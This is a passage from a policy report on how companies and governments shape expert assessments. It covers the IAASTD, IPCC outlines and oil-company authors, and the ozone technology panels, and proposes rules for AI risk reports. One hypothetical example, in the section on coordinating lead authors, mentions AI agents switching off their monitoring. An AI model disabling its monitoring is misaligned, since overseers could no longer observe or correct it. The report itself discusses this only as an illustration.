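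The draft summary gave more space to the risks of biotechnology than to its benefits. It called the evidence for high yields from GM crops inconclusive. It also warned that giving biotechnology more prominence could strengthen the industry's hold over agricultural research in developing countries.

In an editorial, *Nature* said the companies were wrong to leave, but it called the draft chapter on biotechnology "over-cautious and unbalanced". It also said most agricultural scientists and policymakers agreed that biotechnology alone could not reduce hunger and poverty. If the editorial was right about both the chapter and the limits of biotechnology, some of the changes the companies wanted would have corrected the report and others would have diluted it. CropLife said its members might return if the other participants became more even-handed, so the authors could have won the companies' support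 by changing the wording.

The companies stayed out, and governments met in April 2008 to approve the final text. Its summary was lukewarm about biotechnology, recommending that research focus on local priorities that communities would help choose. Nearly 60 governments approved the report, but the United States, Canada and Australia withheld full approval. The US and Canadian complaints resembled those of the companies. The US government objected in an annex to the summary that the findings did not treat new technologies, including biotechnology, in a balanced way, and Canada asked for more balanced and objective analysis.

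*Nature* had predicted that the exit would damage the assessment's credibility. *Food Fight*, a later article on why the assessment failed, concluded that "almost everything that could go wrong did". It listed disputes over agribusiness, globalization and traditional knowledge as well as biotechnology, so the companies' exit was at most one cause among several. The United States and Canada were major growers of GM crops, so their governments might have objected even if the companies had stayed.

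The companies' years inside the project made their departure more damaging. An outside critic of the biotechnology chapter would have attracted less attention than a founding participant who resigned over it. Global Agriculture's *How the Science Media Failed the IAASTD* suggests that this was the purpose, arguing that participants usually abandon such negotiations to discredit the result. CropLife called the departure "a most reluctant decision". Whatever the motive, making a company a partner allows it to bargain over the text by threatening a public walkout.

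### Legitimacy without a veto

Several proposals for AI assessments are designed to win political support without letting any one participant block the text. Most concern governments, but they also affect how much influence companies can have.

Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 countries, including the leading AI powers, that would vote on the annual report. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 countries, voted to change it. Any country could add a dissenting footnote. A company that wanted a sentence changed would therefore have to persuade 27 governments, whereas under a unanimity rule it would need only one.

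Pouget and colleagues suggested splitting the work between two reports. Governments would help the UN write a broad assessment every few years, which would have political weight. Independent scientists elsewhere would publish a faster annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The two teams could share some advisers and attend each other's meetings, but the scientists would not wait for governments to agree before publishing. Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against a purely technical, scientist-led process of its own. They feared that it could dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that involving member states would bring.

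The UN AI Panel is fairly close to the model they advised against. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement on keeping the panel independent of large technology companies. The resolution that created the panel did not set out its working methods, so the panel's leaders have to write them.

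Those rules could allow companies to endorse findings without bargaining. The panel would finish the text first, then ask each developer to mark every main finding "agree", "disagree" or "no comment", because a single signature on the whole report would not show which warnings the company accepted. The panel would publish all the answers, including any refusals to take part. It should expect many refusals, since even in the invented example the staff refused to sign a true warning 60% of the time.

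## Deciding what the report will cover

Readers cannot examine the answer to a question that the assessment team never asked. If the commissioners of an AI report leave out the models that companies use internally before release, every sentence in the report could still be accurate. Comparing the report with earlier drafts or with its own chapters would not reveal the gap, because none of them would mention the subject.

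A report may also leave out a subject for innocent reasons, such as page limits or too little research on it. To tell whether an interested party got a subject removed, outsiders need the original list of questions and a record of who asked for cuts. They can get both for the IPCC, because the panel publishes the outlines its experts propose and reporters follow the meetings where governments change them.

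### How the IPCC writes an outline

An IPCC outline lists chapter titles with bullet points under each. Experts draft it, and governments then have to agree to it. The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group Contribution* (2025) describes the first stage for the next volume on mitigation (reducing greenhouse gas emissions).

Governments, observer organizations and the IPCC's elected scientists nominated 2,210 people for a scoping meeting covering all the main volumes. The scientists in charge of the mitigation volume chose 68 of them. The experts met for five days in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024. The organizers deliberately gave them no draft structure and asked them to name 8 to 12 themes that the volume had to cover. The organizers drew up a list of chapters from the answers, and the experts wrote the bullet points.

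The IPCC published the experts' main disagreements along with the draft. For example, some experts wanted a separate chapter on removing carbon dioxide from the air because research on it had grown quickly, while others feared this would exaggerate its importance. The experts kept the chapter and put the words "limits, and risks" in its title.

Governments took up the draft in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. They work by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a bullet point for hours. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said the discussion "had some of the quality of an approval session" for a finished report (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*). Once governments had agreed on the outlines, the IPCC could appoint authors, and it named 664 that August. Authors then draft on their own until the review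 stage. The outline leaves them much freedom in how they treat each topic (De Pryck, *Governmental Approval*).

### What governments removed in 2025

One of the longest arguments in Hangzhou was about ex-post evaluation, which means checking after the fact what a policy achieved, such as how much of a country's fall in emissions came from its carbon tax. The experts' draft called for it in five bullet points. The agreed text, the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group III Contribution* (2025), does not contain the term.

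Saudi Arabia's delegate said that the IPCC should not be the "judge" of climate policies, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). China argued that evaluating individual countries' policies is not science because it depends on value judgments. Bose (2025) reported in *IPCC*, a Third World Network article, that India found the term "ex-post analysis" too narrow and preferred a general "assessment of policies". Switzerland wanted to keep the original term. New Zealand's delegate replied to the critics that "assessing sectoral policies is not policy prescriptive", and an IPCC vice-chair objected that governments were "questioning science that we always assessed".

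New Zealand had the better argument. The IPCC's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and it can report that a tax reduced emissions by 5% without telling any country to adopt one. The same governments also accepted "ex-post evaluations" in the outline of a guide to adapting to climate change, which the IPCC (2025) adopted at the same session. Countries would use that guide to evaluate their own programs. The opponents therefore probably objected to having the IPCC evaluate their climate policies, not to the method.

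Other changes are easiest to see side by side.

| Experts' draft | Agreed outline |
|---|---|
| "Ex-post policy analysis and evaluation" (in six chapters) | "Policies and implementation as appropriate" |
| "Emissions associated with existing and planned long-lived infrastructure" | Nothing equivalent |
| "Navigating transitions from unabated fossil fuels to electrification and clean energy carriers" | Redrafted during the talks as "Energy transitions", according to Bose, but the agreed text contains neither that phrase nor any mention of fossil fuels |
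| "Energy governance, political economy, and lock in effects" | "Energy governance and political economy" |

Saudi Arabia said it wanted the second change because planned power plants have not emitted anything yet, so they don't belong in a chapter on past and current emissions. Norway and Switzerland offered to drop the words "existing and planned", which would have met that objection, but the bullet point was still removed.

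Oil producers were not the only governments that asked for cuts. Canada, Nepal, Norway and others objected to a bullet point on governing solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) because they did not consider it a form of mitigation. Governments removed the bullet point. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove "tipping points" from a chapter title in the volume on physical science, but the scientists leading that volume replied that research on the subject was growing and that many of the experts had stressed its importance. The term stayed, with a footnote defining it.

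It is not yet clear how much the cuts will matter. The agreed text keeps the chapter 2 bullet point on policies, although Bose wrote that governments had dropped it entirely. The bullet point no longer includes the term "ex-post", but it still asks authors to cover policies' "impacts on emissions and drivers", so an author who wants to assess carbon taxes can do it there. Merner (2025), an observer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts in *Delays and Disagreements* that authors can still cover the missing topics but expects the cuts to make findings about them harder to communicate. A fair test will be whether the finished volume evaluates past policies as thoroughly as the previous one did.

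The meeting also ran more than 30 hours over. Many delegates from small island states and the poorest countries had to leave, and the others made the final decisions without them. Long negotiations favor participants who can afford to stay, as a frontier developer certainly could.

### What developers would want in or out

Neither AI assessment lets companies vote on its outline. Organizers who ask developers for advice on scope should still know which subjects the companies would like covered, and how. The table shows preferences inferred from how developers make money, not requests that any company has made.

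| Subject | Where a typical developer's interest points | Where developers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as help with cyberattacks | Toward calling the risk manageable with existing safeguards | Companies that run models on their own servers can monitor users, so they gain if the report stresses monitoring. Companies that let users download models lose. |
| Loss of control | Away from incidents involving its own products, and toward future risks that make the technology sound powerful | Companies that advertise their safety work gain from attention to the subject. Companies that have called the risk far-fetched do not. |
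| Job losses | Toward higher productivity, and away from layoffs | Companies selling AI agents to employers gain from claims that agents can do whole jobs. Companies selling mainly to consumers gain less. |
| Energy use | Toward low figures per request, and away from total demand | Companies with efficient chips and data centers gain from published comparisons. |
| Copyright | Toward leaving it out, since opponents could quote a finding in court | Companies that own large archives or have bought licenses could gain from strict rules that rivals can't afford to follow. |
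| Market concentration | Toward leaving it out, if the company is a leader | Smaller developers gain from a strong finding, especially if they rent computing power from a larger rival. |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | No common direction | Companies that keep their models closed gain from a focus on misuse. Companies that release them gain from a focus on access and competition. |
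| Models used inside the company before release | Toward leaving it out, since the findings could expose research plans and lead to rules on research | Companies that already admit outside inspectors have less to lose. Companies that are behind may want the leaders to disclose more. |

Inviting several developers works best where their interests conflict. If a closed developer exaggerated the danger of open-weight models, a company that releases them would probably object. But developers have similar interests when the topic is their internal use of models before release, so five would mostly give the same advice as one. Organizers therefore need people without company ties to propose questions about internal use, and probably about copyright and energy too.

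Developers can also gain from exaggeration and from strict rules. A company raising money might welcome a chapter predicting that AI will soon do most office work. A large company might welcome mandatory safety tests that cost $20 million per model. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

Some developers have publicly asked for rules that would slow them down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Axios reported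 in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be shaping regulation to serve themselves.

An executive could propose much of this plan out of either sincere worry or pure self-interest. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and it concerns internal use, which most developers would rather not discuss. Testing requirements fit Sacks's charge better, since smaller developers trying to catch up would find them harder to afford. The six-week delay hurt Anthropic only modestly.

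The organizers of an assessment can include loss of control because the evidence warrants it, without determining why developers want it included. But they shouldn't treat a developer's concern about one danger as advice on how to rank the others, because a company can sincerely worry about loss of control and still prefer a report that leaves out copyright.

### How the two AI assessments chose their subjects

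Bengio wrote in the foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report that the team had narrowed its scope to emerging risks "following extensive consultation", but did not name those consulted. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons: high uncertainty about these risks makes careful analysis especially valuable, and other bodies, including the UN AI Panel, could cover the wider concerns. A footnote lists the dropped subjects, which include bias, environmental impacts, copyright and privacy.

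Most developers would probably be glad that the 2026 edition dropped copyright and environmental impacts, but that is weak evidence that they influenced the decision. Governments had already singled out risks at the frontier of AI in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The 2026 edition also kept sections on loss of control, job losses and open-weight models, each of which at least some developers would have preferred to avoid. Most readers aren't told when a subject is dropped, but the footnote makes this change easy to notice.

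Leaving a subject to another body works only if that body covers it. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN AI Panel's first report also emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and gave "much thinner treatment" to the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. Because the Panel had not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, readers could not tell whether it had emphasized the most important ones or just the ones its members study. Tucker and colleagues observed that the emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members, though they did not question anyone's integrity.

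If that explains the ranking, the problem is bias rather than a conflict of interest, and more rules about company ties would not fix it. Bengio also chairs one of the two assessments and co-chairs the other, so the assessments' agreement that frontier risks come first is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

### Who writes the questions, and who can remove them

The commissioner of a new report first has to choose who drafts the list of questions. The report's scientists can do it quickly, but they may favor the subjects they work on. A scoping meeting like the one in Kuala Lumpur brings in more views, but those views depend on who can nominate participants. Observer organizations can nominate experts for IPCC scoping meetings. In Hangzhou the UK objected to granting observer status to the Gas Exporting Countries Forum. Saudi Arabia said it would oppose the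 other 16 applicants if the UK singled out the Forum, and the UK gave way. The commissioner of an AI report could let companies submit questions in writing, like anyone else, while keeping their employees out of the group that draws up the list.

The rules for changing the list should make it easier to add a question than to remove one. On a 40-member panel, five members might be enough to add a question, while removing one would take 27 votes. Oweke counted four employees of large technology firms on the UN AI Panel. Under these rules, those four could not add or remove a question by themselves, but under a unanimity rule, any one of them could keep a question off the list.

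If subjects are easy to add, the list may grow long and leave less room for each one. A developer that failed to remove a chapter on job losses might take advantage of this by proposing three more, on what AI can do for health, education and the climate. All three would be reasonable subjects, but together they could push job losses to the back of the report. The commissioner should therefore set page limits when settling the list, and could give a subject with little evidence a single paragraph on what evidence is missing.

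Publishing the rejected questions would take a page or two. An entry might read: "Two academics proposed a question about models used inside companies before release. It was rejected because there is too little public evidence." Readers could judge whether that reason was good enough, and another body could take up the question. The list should also name anyone who asked for a question to be removed, since a company may be less willing to ask if the request will be published.

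## Company employees as authors: the climate panel

The IPCC has often chosen oil company employees to work on its reports. According to the US news site Truthout, people from oil companies have served as authors and editors since the panel began. Nobody seems to have shown that they weakened a chapter. But their presence has repeatedly drawn protests, and because the IPCC judges its authors' conflicts of interest in private, outsiders can't check whether it does so well.

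### How authors get the job

The IPCC's secretariat asks governments and observer organizations to nominate experts within roughly three months, according to the book chapter *Order of Scientific Assessment*. Each main volume has an elected bureau that oversees it. Under the IPCC's procedures (2018), the bureau picks authors from the nominees and can add other experts known for their published work.

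A government can nominate a company's employee, although companies are not listed as nominators themselves. The US government proposed an ExxonMobil scientist for the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, according to the Global Policy Forum (2017). Saudi Arabia proposed an economist from Saudi Aramco, its state oil company, for the next volume on cutting emissions.

When choosing authors, the bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. It also has to include authors from different regions, with at least one, and normally two or more, from developing countries. None of these criteria concerns an author's employer, which the IPCC leaves to its conflict-of-interest policy.

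Two or three coordinating lead authors usually run a chapter, and a larger group of lead authors writes it with them. The chapter on energy systems in the next volume has 14 lead authors. Contributing authors send in text or data. Two to four review editors, who write none of the chapter, check that the team has properly considered reviewers' comments.

A coordinating lead author's formal duties are mostly administrative. The coordinator must deliver a complete, high-quality chapter on time and make sure it treats subjects shared with other chapters consistently. The coordinator can also influence who drafts each passage, how long it is and which outside experts the team invites to contribute. Suppose the invented finding about AI agents switching off their monitoring fell within such a chapter. The coordinator could not delete the 6% figure if the other authors wanted to keep it, but could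 suggest that the most skeptical author draft the passage, or propose half a page for it and four pages for successful safeguards.

The IPCC limits this influence. Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that conflict with the consensus, so a coordinator may not leave out a well-supported minority position. Authors are also supposed to base their statements of certainty mainly on the evidence and the level of agreement in the published literature. One author's disagreement should therefore not lower the stated confidence in a finding, though that author can still argue about which studies deserve weight.

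### What the IPCC counts as a conflict

The IPCC approved its conflict-of-interest policy in November 2011 and last amended it in 2024. The policy covers the panel's elected leaders, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff who support them. It does not list contributing authors or outside reviewers.

Before starting work, each author fills in a form about paid employment, research funding, investments, patents and other interests, and reports any changes every year. Only current interests count, which include a pending application for a job at an oil company but usually not a job that ended years ago. The bureau that selected the author then evaluates the form, which is awkward because it would have to reverse its own choice if it found a serious conflict.

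An author with a conflict of interest can often resolve it, for example by selling shares or by recusal from the relevant discussions and decisions. Otherwise the IPCC excludes the author, though in "exceptional circumstances" it can accept the conflict if the author offers a "unique contribution" and the conflict can be managed so that it does not harm the report. A committee of the IPCC's elected executives and two legal experts from UN bodies decides such cases. If the committee lets the author stay, it must publish the conflict and the reasons for its decision.

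Everything else stays confidential, and the IPCC destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends. The policy is meant to encourage participation as well as protect public trust, and confidentiality may make some experts more willing to serve. Because of it, though, readers can learn where an author works but not why the bureau considered the job acceptable.

An oil company salary is a hard case because the policy contains two different tests. Under the formal definition, an interest is a conflict if it could significantly impair an author's objectivity, as a long-term job at Aramco plausibly could for someone writing about the future of oil. But where the policy distinguishes conflict from bias, it says a conflict exists when someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from the report's conclusions. An economist's pay is unlikely to change because a chapter says that carbon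 taxes work, so the same job might not be a conflict under that test.

Two news reports from September 2026 suggest that the IPCC leans toward the narrower reading. Both cover an investigation by journalists from several countries into the 223 people writing the next mitigation volume. *Recherche enthüllt Öl-Lobbyismus beim Weltklimarat* (Haas and Denker, 2026), from the German broadcaster ZDF, reports that 29 of them had contacts in the oil and gas industry. *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?* (2026), from the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that *The Guardian* identified 20 cases that raised concerns about conflicts of interest, more than half of them involving Saudi organizations. Only two of the 223 worked for Aramco, so most of the cases involved looser ties, such as joint research.

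The IPCC told ZDF that a professional affiliation does not by itself create a conflict. It said the bureau had found no conflicts of interest among the authors and had not needed to refer anyone to the committee. But Kevin Elliott, a research ethicist at Michigan State University, said the case of one of the Aramco employees, a lead author of the energy systems chapter, should definitely fall under the policy. The IPCC's author list gives that person's affiliation only as Imperial College London, where the post is honorary.

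Elliott's reading fits the formal definition better. The bureau may have had good reasons for its decision; for example, some authors may have agreed to stay out of certain discussions. But it does not have to publish those reasons if it reports that every potential conflict has been resolved, because the IPCC must explain itself only when it admits that a conflict remains unresolved.

### The letter about the 1.5°C report

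The policy had been in force for more than five years when the IPCC chose authors for its report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC's *List of selected Authors* (2017) includes Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil as a lead author of chapter 2, which covers ways to cut emissions fast enough to meet that limit. Another author worked for Saudi Aramco.

In a letter on April 27, 2017, 108 civil society organizations asked the IPCC to reconsider the appointments. They argued that the two companies would lose profits if governments made the necessary emissions cuts, and that the appointments broke the IPCC's own policy. ETC Group's *Civil society* (2017), a press release about the letter, said that Kheshgi had long argued for geoengineering (large-scale technologies to counteract warming). The signatories feared that these technologies would let companies keep extracting oil. ETC Group also objected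 that the IPCC had accepted none of the researchers nominated by independent civil society groups.

The IPCC replied that it had passed the concerns to "the body responsible for these matters". It kept both authors.

The October 2018 report did not favor the oil industry. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, it gave the world 12 years to rein in emissions and avoid the worst effects of warming. A 2021 article reposted by Energy Bulletin attributed most of the momentum behind climate action at the time to the report. The US government, which had proposed Kheshgi, would "note" the report but not "welcome" it, because welcoming it would have implied endorsement. Having a nominee on the author team evidently did not win the government's support.

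The report's reception shows that including two company employees did not prevent a stark overall message, but it provides little evidence about whether they influenced narrower conclusions. ETC Group was concerned that chapter 2 would favor risky technologies over direct cuts in emissions, and a report can do that while still calling for urgent action. To test the claim, someone would have to compare the chapter's treatment of those technologies with the studies it cites.

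### The economist from Aramco

Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist, has worked for Saudi Aramco for almost two decades. In August 2025 the IPCC named him one of three coordinating lead authors of a chapter in its next report (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). The chapter advises governments on policies for cutting emissions from fossil fuels.

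Critics had objected since the nomination became public that summer. Tzeporah Berman, who founded the secretariat of a campaign for a treaty against fossil fuels, called it one of "the most blatant examples of political capture" by the oil industry. The Energy Mix's *‘Blatant Political Capture’ Feared as Saudi Aramco Economist Nominated* reported her comment and the view of an unnamed insider, who thought the nomination damaged the IPCC's reputation and might be meant to.

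The choice of chapter made the appointment more sensitive. Saudi Arabia, which had argued in Hangzhou against having the IPCC judge past climate policies, then nominated an employee of its oil company to help lead the chapter on policies. Mathiesen reported in POLITICO that the scientists in charge of the volume proposed Babiker over dozens of other highly qualified nominees. One was Jan Minx of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who specializes in analyzing the outcomes of climate policies.

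This does not show that Babiker will avoid the subject. Most nominees for such jobs are not selected, and the IPCC may have valued experience of leading a chapter more than Minx's skills. But if Saudi Arabia wanted to limit findings about past policies, filling a coordinator's post in that chapter would help.

Mathiesen described Babiker, an economist, as a qualified academic with a long record of work for the IPCC. In the previous mitigation volume, published in 2022, Babiker was one of two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on measures that span several sectors. The IPCC printed "Saudi Aramco" beside Babiker's name in that volume's list of contributors.

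Defenders can also point to shared authorship. The IPCC told ZDF that no single author, institution, industry or country determines a report's conclusions. Babiker has two fellow coordinators and a team of lead authors, any of whom can object to a biased passage. This protects against crude changes, such as deleting a well-known result, but it protects less well against a coordinator who gives a subject too little space, because the other authors have their own sections to write.

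Open review provides another check. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and governments and experts comment on the second, normally for eight weeks each. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies after it accepts the report, so a coordinator who ignored a strong objection would leave a public record of it. Reviewers can easily point out a missing study, but they don't see the arguments inside the team or the authors' conflict-of-interest forms.

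Regional balance is a less convincing defense of this particular appointment. Experts from oil-producing and developing countries add knowledge that a team of Europeans and Americans would lack, and many energy specialists in those countries may work for a state company. But the IPCC also recruited authors from Saudi universities and from KAPSARC, an energy research center that the Saudi government funds, so it could have had Saudi expertise without an Aramco employee. Journalists raised concerns about some of those authors too. One professor on the energy systems chapter did joint research with Aramco while working for the IPCC.

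Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist at the University of Lausanne and an IPCC author, once met Babiker at breakfast during an IPCC meeting. According to Rzeczpospolita, Steinberger asked whether working for Aramco was a conflict of interest, and Babiker replied that the job was on the disclosure form. That answer was correct under the rules, but a disclosure form shows only that an interest exists. Steinberger told Truthout in 2022 that filling in forms does not stop authors from putting their employer's interests first.

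### Did their chapters come out weaker?

No published study seems to have compared IPCC chapters with and without company authors. The comparison would be difficult because chapters cover different subjects and company authors are not spread among them at random. An oil company scientist is more likely to work on carbon capture than on public transport, so a difference in tone between chapters might come from the subject.

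The evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Besides Babiker, the 2022 volume had a longtime Chevron employee as review editor for its energy systems chapter. Truthout reported that the volume discussed the fossil fuel industry's efforts to block climate policy throughout its nearly 3,000 pages. Company participation did not keep this unwelcome subject out of the volume, and governments controlled the stage at which it was cut from the summary. But the best-known passages on the industry's role came from chapters on policy and on consumer demand, not from the chapter that Babiker helped lead.

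Haas and Denker point to carbon capture and storage, which removes carbon dioxide from industrial exhaust and buries it. Oil companies and oil-producing states benefit from the technology because it could let them sell fuel for longer. Haas and Denker argue that the IPCC overrated it in its last assessment, because pilot plants often captured only 30% to 60% of the gas. Detlef van Vuuren, a climate modeler at Utrecht University, told them that current scenarios rely on carbon capture less than those of the early 2010s did.

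That may be a real error, but it is poor evidence that company authors caused it. The journalists examined the ties of 223 authors who are writing the next report, not the one that supposedly overrated carbon capture. Researchers across the field may also have been too optimistic about the technology, in which case a team with no company ties could have made the same mistake.

The evidence against company authors concerns how their involvement looks and their opportunity to influence the text. Nobody has demonstrated an effect on the text, though the studies of medical guidelines give some reason to expect a modest one. Researchers could look for an effect in the 2022 volume by comparing the published drafts, comments and replies for Babiker's chapter with the studies it cites. They can't yet do the same for the next volume. Its author teams met in Paris in December 2025 and in Riyadh in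 May 2026, according to the IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change*, but it still has no agreed publication date.

### Rules for an AI report

The organizers of an AI report can set rules for authors without proof of harm. They have to weigh a possible loss of candor and a likely loss of trust against the expertise each rule would exclude.

Publishing declarations of interests is the option with the fewest drawbacks. Each entry could list an author's employer, any shares in AI companies, research funding and pending job applications, without stating amounts. A few candidates might decline to serve for privacy reasons, but the organizers could still draw on everyone else's knowledge. The ozone panels already publish their members' declarations, and the UN AI Panel, whose members include technology company employees, could do the same. Declarations would let readers see when an author listed only under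 a university also has ties to an AI company, though they would not stop that author from softening a sentence.

Keeping company employees from leading chapters also loses fairly little. An engineer who has built monitoring for AI agents can still explain its failures as an ordinary author while someone else organizes the chapter. The main loss would be an occasional candidate who is both an excellent coordinator and a leading specialist. The rule would have prevented the dispute over Babiker's new post, but not the 2017 protest, which was against any authorship by the two companies' employees.

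A cap on the number of employees should apply to each chapter, because a few people can matter a good deal in a team of 14 even if they are a small share of all authors. Two Aramco employees among 223 authors are less than 1%, and the 29 authors with industry contacts are 13%. The cap should also count employees of all developers together, because the developers' interests often coincide. If a chapter on safeguards could have only one employee, the organizers might have to choose between a specialist in monitoring and a specialist in preventing misuse, but they could ask the other to review the draft.

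The more broadly the organizers define a conflict of interest, the more expertise the report loses through recusal. If employees leave the room only when the team discusses their own company's models, the report loses little, but they can still weaken findings about the whole industry, such as "no current safeguard reliably prevents this," which is unwelcome to every developer. If they had to leave for findings like that one, they would miss most of the chapter and add little as authors. A workable compromise is to let them answer technical questions and then leave before the others settle the wording and the level of confidence.

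Barring current employees gives the clearest protection but loses the most expertise. Employees may know things they have never published, such as which internal tests their colleagues distrust or which safeguards fail under heavy use. Former employees who have sold their shares could fill part of the gap, but the field changes so quickly that their knowledge may be out of date within a year, and some would have signed confidentiality agreements. A ban on employees would not cover professors with company grants, so the organizers would still need to publish declarations of interest.

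For chapters that judge how dangerous AI models are or how well safeguards work, a ban on company employees as authors probably does more good than harm, because employees can still supply evidence and review drafts. The organizers could allow exceptions modeled on the IPCC's "unique contribution" clause, with a stricter duty to explain each one. Before drafting began, they would publish the author's name, the conflict of interest, and the knowledge they could not find elsewhere. If they can't say what that knowledge is, they should ask the person to review the draft instead.

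## Company engineers as assessors: the ozone technology panel

Oil company employees are a small minority of the IPCC's authors. The panel that advised governments on replacing ozone-depleting chemicals relied far more on company engineers, and its advice on most of those chemicals proved right or slightly cautious. The panel is the strongest precedent for including companies in an assessment. But it had a bad experience with the makers and users of one pesticide, methyl bromide, and comparing that case with the others helps show when including companies works.

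### Three panels, three questions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires governments to review its limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. There are now three, according to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel on how ozone loss affects human health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) on what could replace the harmful chemicals.

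Company engineers sit mainly on TEAP and its committees. Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology*, counted 230 technical experts from industry, government and universities who worked on the 1998 technology reports. The effects panel's members came mainly from universities and research institutes. An engineer from a refrigerator company could therefore advise on whether a new coolant worked without gaining a say in the findings on whether the ozone layer was thinning.

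TEAP has about 20 members. Five committees of about 20 people each do much of the work. They cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, refrigeration, and medical and chemical uses. Governments nominate most members or agree to their nomination. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or a government.

Each committee writes its report by consensus, in closed meetings, and must include minority views. Outsiders cannot see the drafts, though they can submit information and comment on the published report. TEAP reviews the report and can attach its own comments, but it can change the text only to fix errors, and only if the committee's co-chairs agree. Governments argue about how to respond to the finished report, whereas in the IPCC they argue about the wording of the summary. TEAP may tell governments that users could give up a chemical by a certain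 date, but it may not recommend a ban or judge any country's policies.

### What the engineers added

Earlier attempts to get this kind of advice had failed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. Rand concluded that the largest possible cut, whatever the cost, was 25%, while the Academy's committee concluded it was 50%. Both surveyed companies, but only the Academy included industry experts, and only a few. Officials who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's claims. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, recounts this history in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002).

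The technology panel's organizers recruited mostly from companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals. They excluded employees of CFC manufacturers, which had a long record of obstruction, until 1990, after the first assessment. Parson found that the panel often reported that companies could cut their use of the chemicals further and faster than people had believed. Those judgments usually proved accurate or somewhat conservative. Critics called the panel too timid about as often as they called it too bold. Within 15 years of the treaty, countries had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

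The companies had good reasons to help. The treaty already required a 50% cut in CFCs, and users expected tighter limits. Engineers who joined a committee could work with specialists from other firms on a problem their own companies had to solve anyway, and they were protected from antitrust law while doing so. They also learned early which products customers would soon need. Many later persuaded others in their industries to switch.

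Parson compares the years before and after the panel began, but other things also changed in that time. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the treaty made cuts compulsory. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, gives more weight to profit. DuPont and ICI, two of the largest CFC makers, had stopped research on alternatives in 1981 because of the cost. Once regulation looked certain, they developed replacements that earned up to ten times as much as CFCs. The two explanations are compatible, since regulation gave companies a reason to look for substitutes and the committees helped users adopt them. Nobody knows how much slower the phase-out would have been without the engineers.

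A panel that includes companies with substitutes to sell may also judge those substitutes too favorably. Many early substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still deplete ozone, though at 2% to 10% of the rate of CFCs. TEAP tried to limit this kind of bias by choosing members with opposing interests. They included people who favored competing technologies, as well as companies that sold substitutes and the customers who would bear the cost if the change came too fast.

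### Halons, from first assessment to phase-out

Halons are gases used to put out fires, for example in computer rooms and aircraft. They contain bromine, which destroys ozone about 40 times as effectively as chlorine does. The 1987 treaty required only a freeze in production, starting in 1992.

The first halon committee, led by Gary Taylor of Canada, took part in the 1989 assessment, according to UNEP. Its members could not agree that a full phase-out was possible, because the alternatives were imperfect. They supported a 60% cut instead, as Gareau recounts. That target turned out to be far too cautious, since industrialized countries stopped making halons by the end of 1993.

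The committee may have been protecting halon users. A more innocent explanation is that its members doubted they could find good enough substitutes, and the phase-out turned out not to depend on substitutes. Parson's book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), which Gareau quotes, explains that only a small fraction of the halon sold was ever used on real fires. Users could save a great deal of halon by ending needless discharges, for example in tests and training, and could draw on large existing stocks when fires did occur.

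The committee also helped change what customers wanted. It was "the catalyst for global efforts", according to a National Academies account. Computer manufacturers confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment, contrary to halon advertisements. Insurers agreed to offer their best rates to buildings that used alternatives to halon.

In June 1992 a British minister told Parliament that the UK was pressing for an international phase-out by the end of 1995, according to Hansard, the official record. Governments meeting in Copenhagen later that year chose a date two years earlier. Some then asked for exemptions so that companies could make more halon for essential uses. The committee replied unanimously that users could do without halon in some of those applications and that existing stocks were adequate, as TEAP reported in UNEP's *Executive Summary of The 1993 Report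 of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). This was a firmer answer than the timid one the committee had reached in 1989, also by consensus and with industry members.

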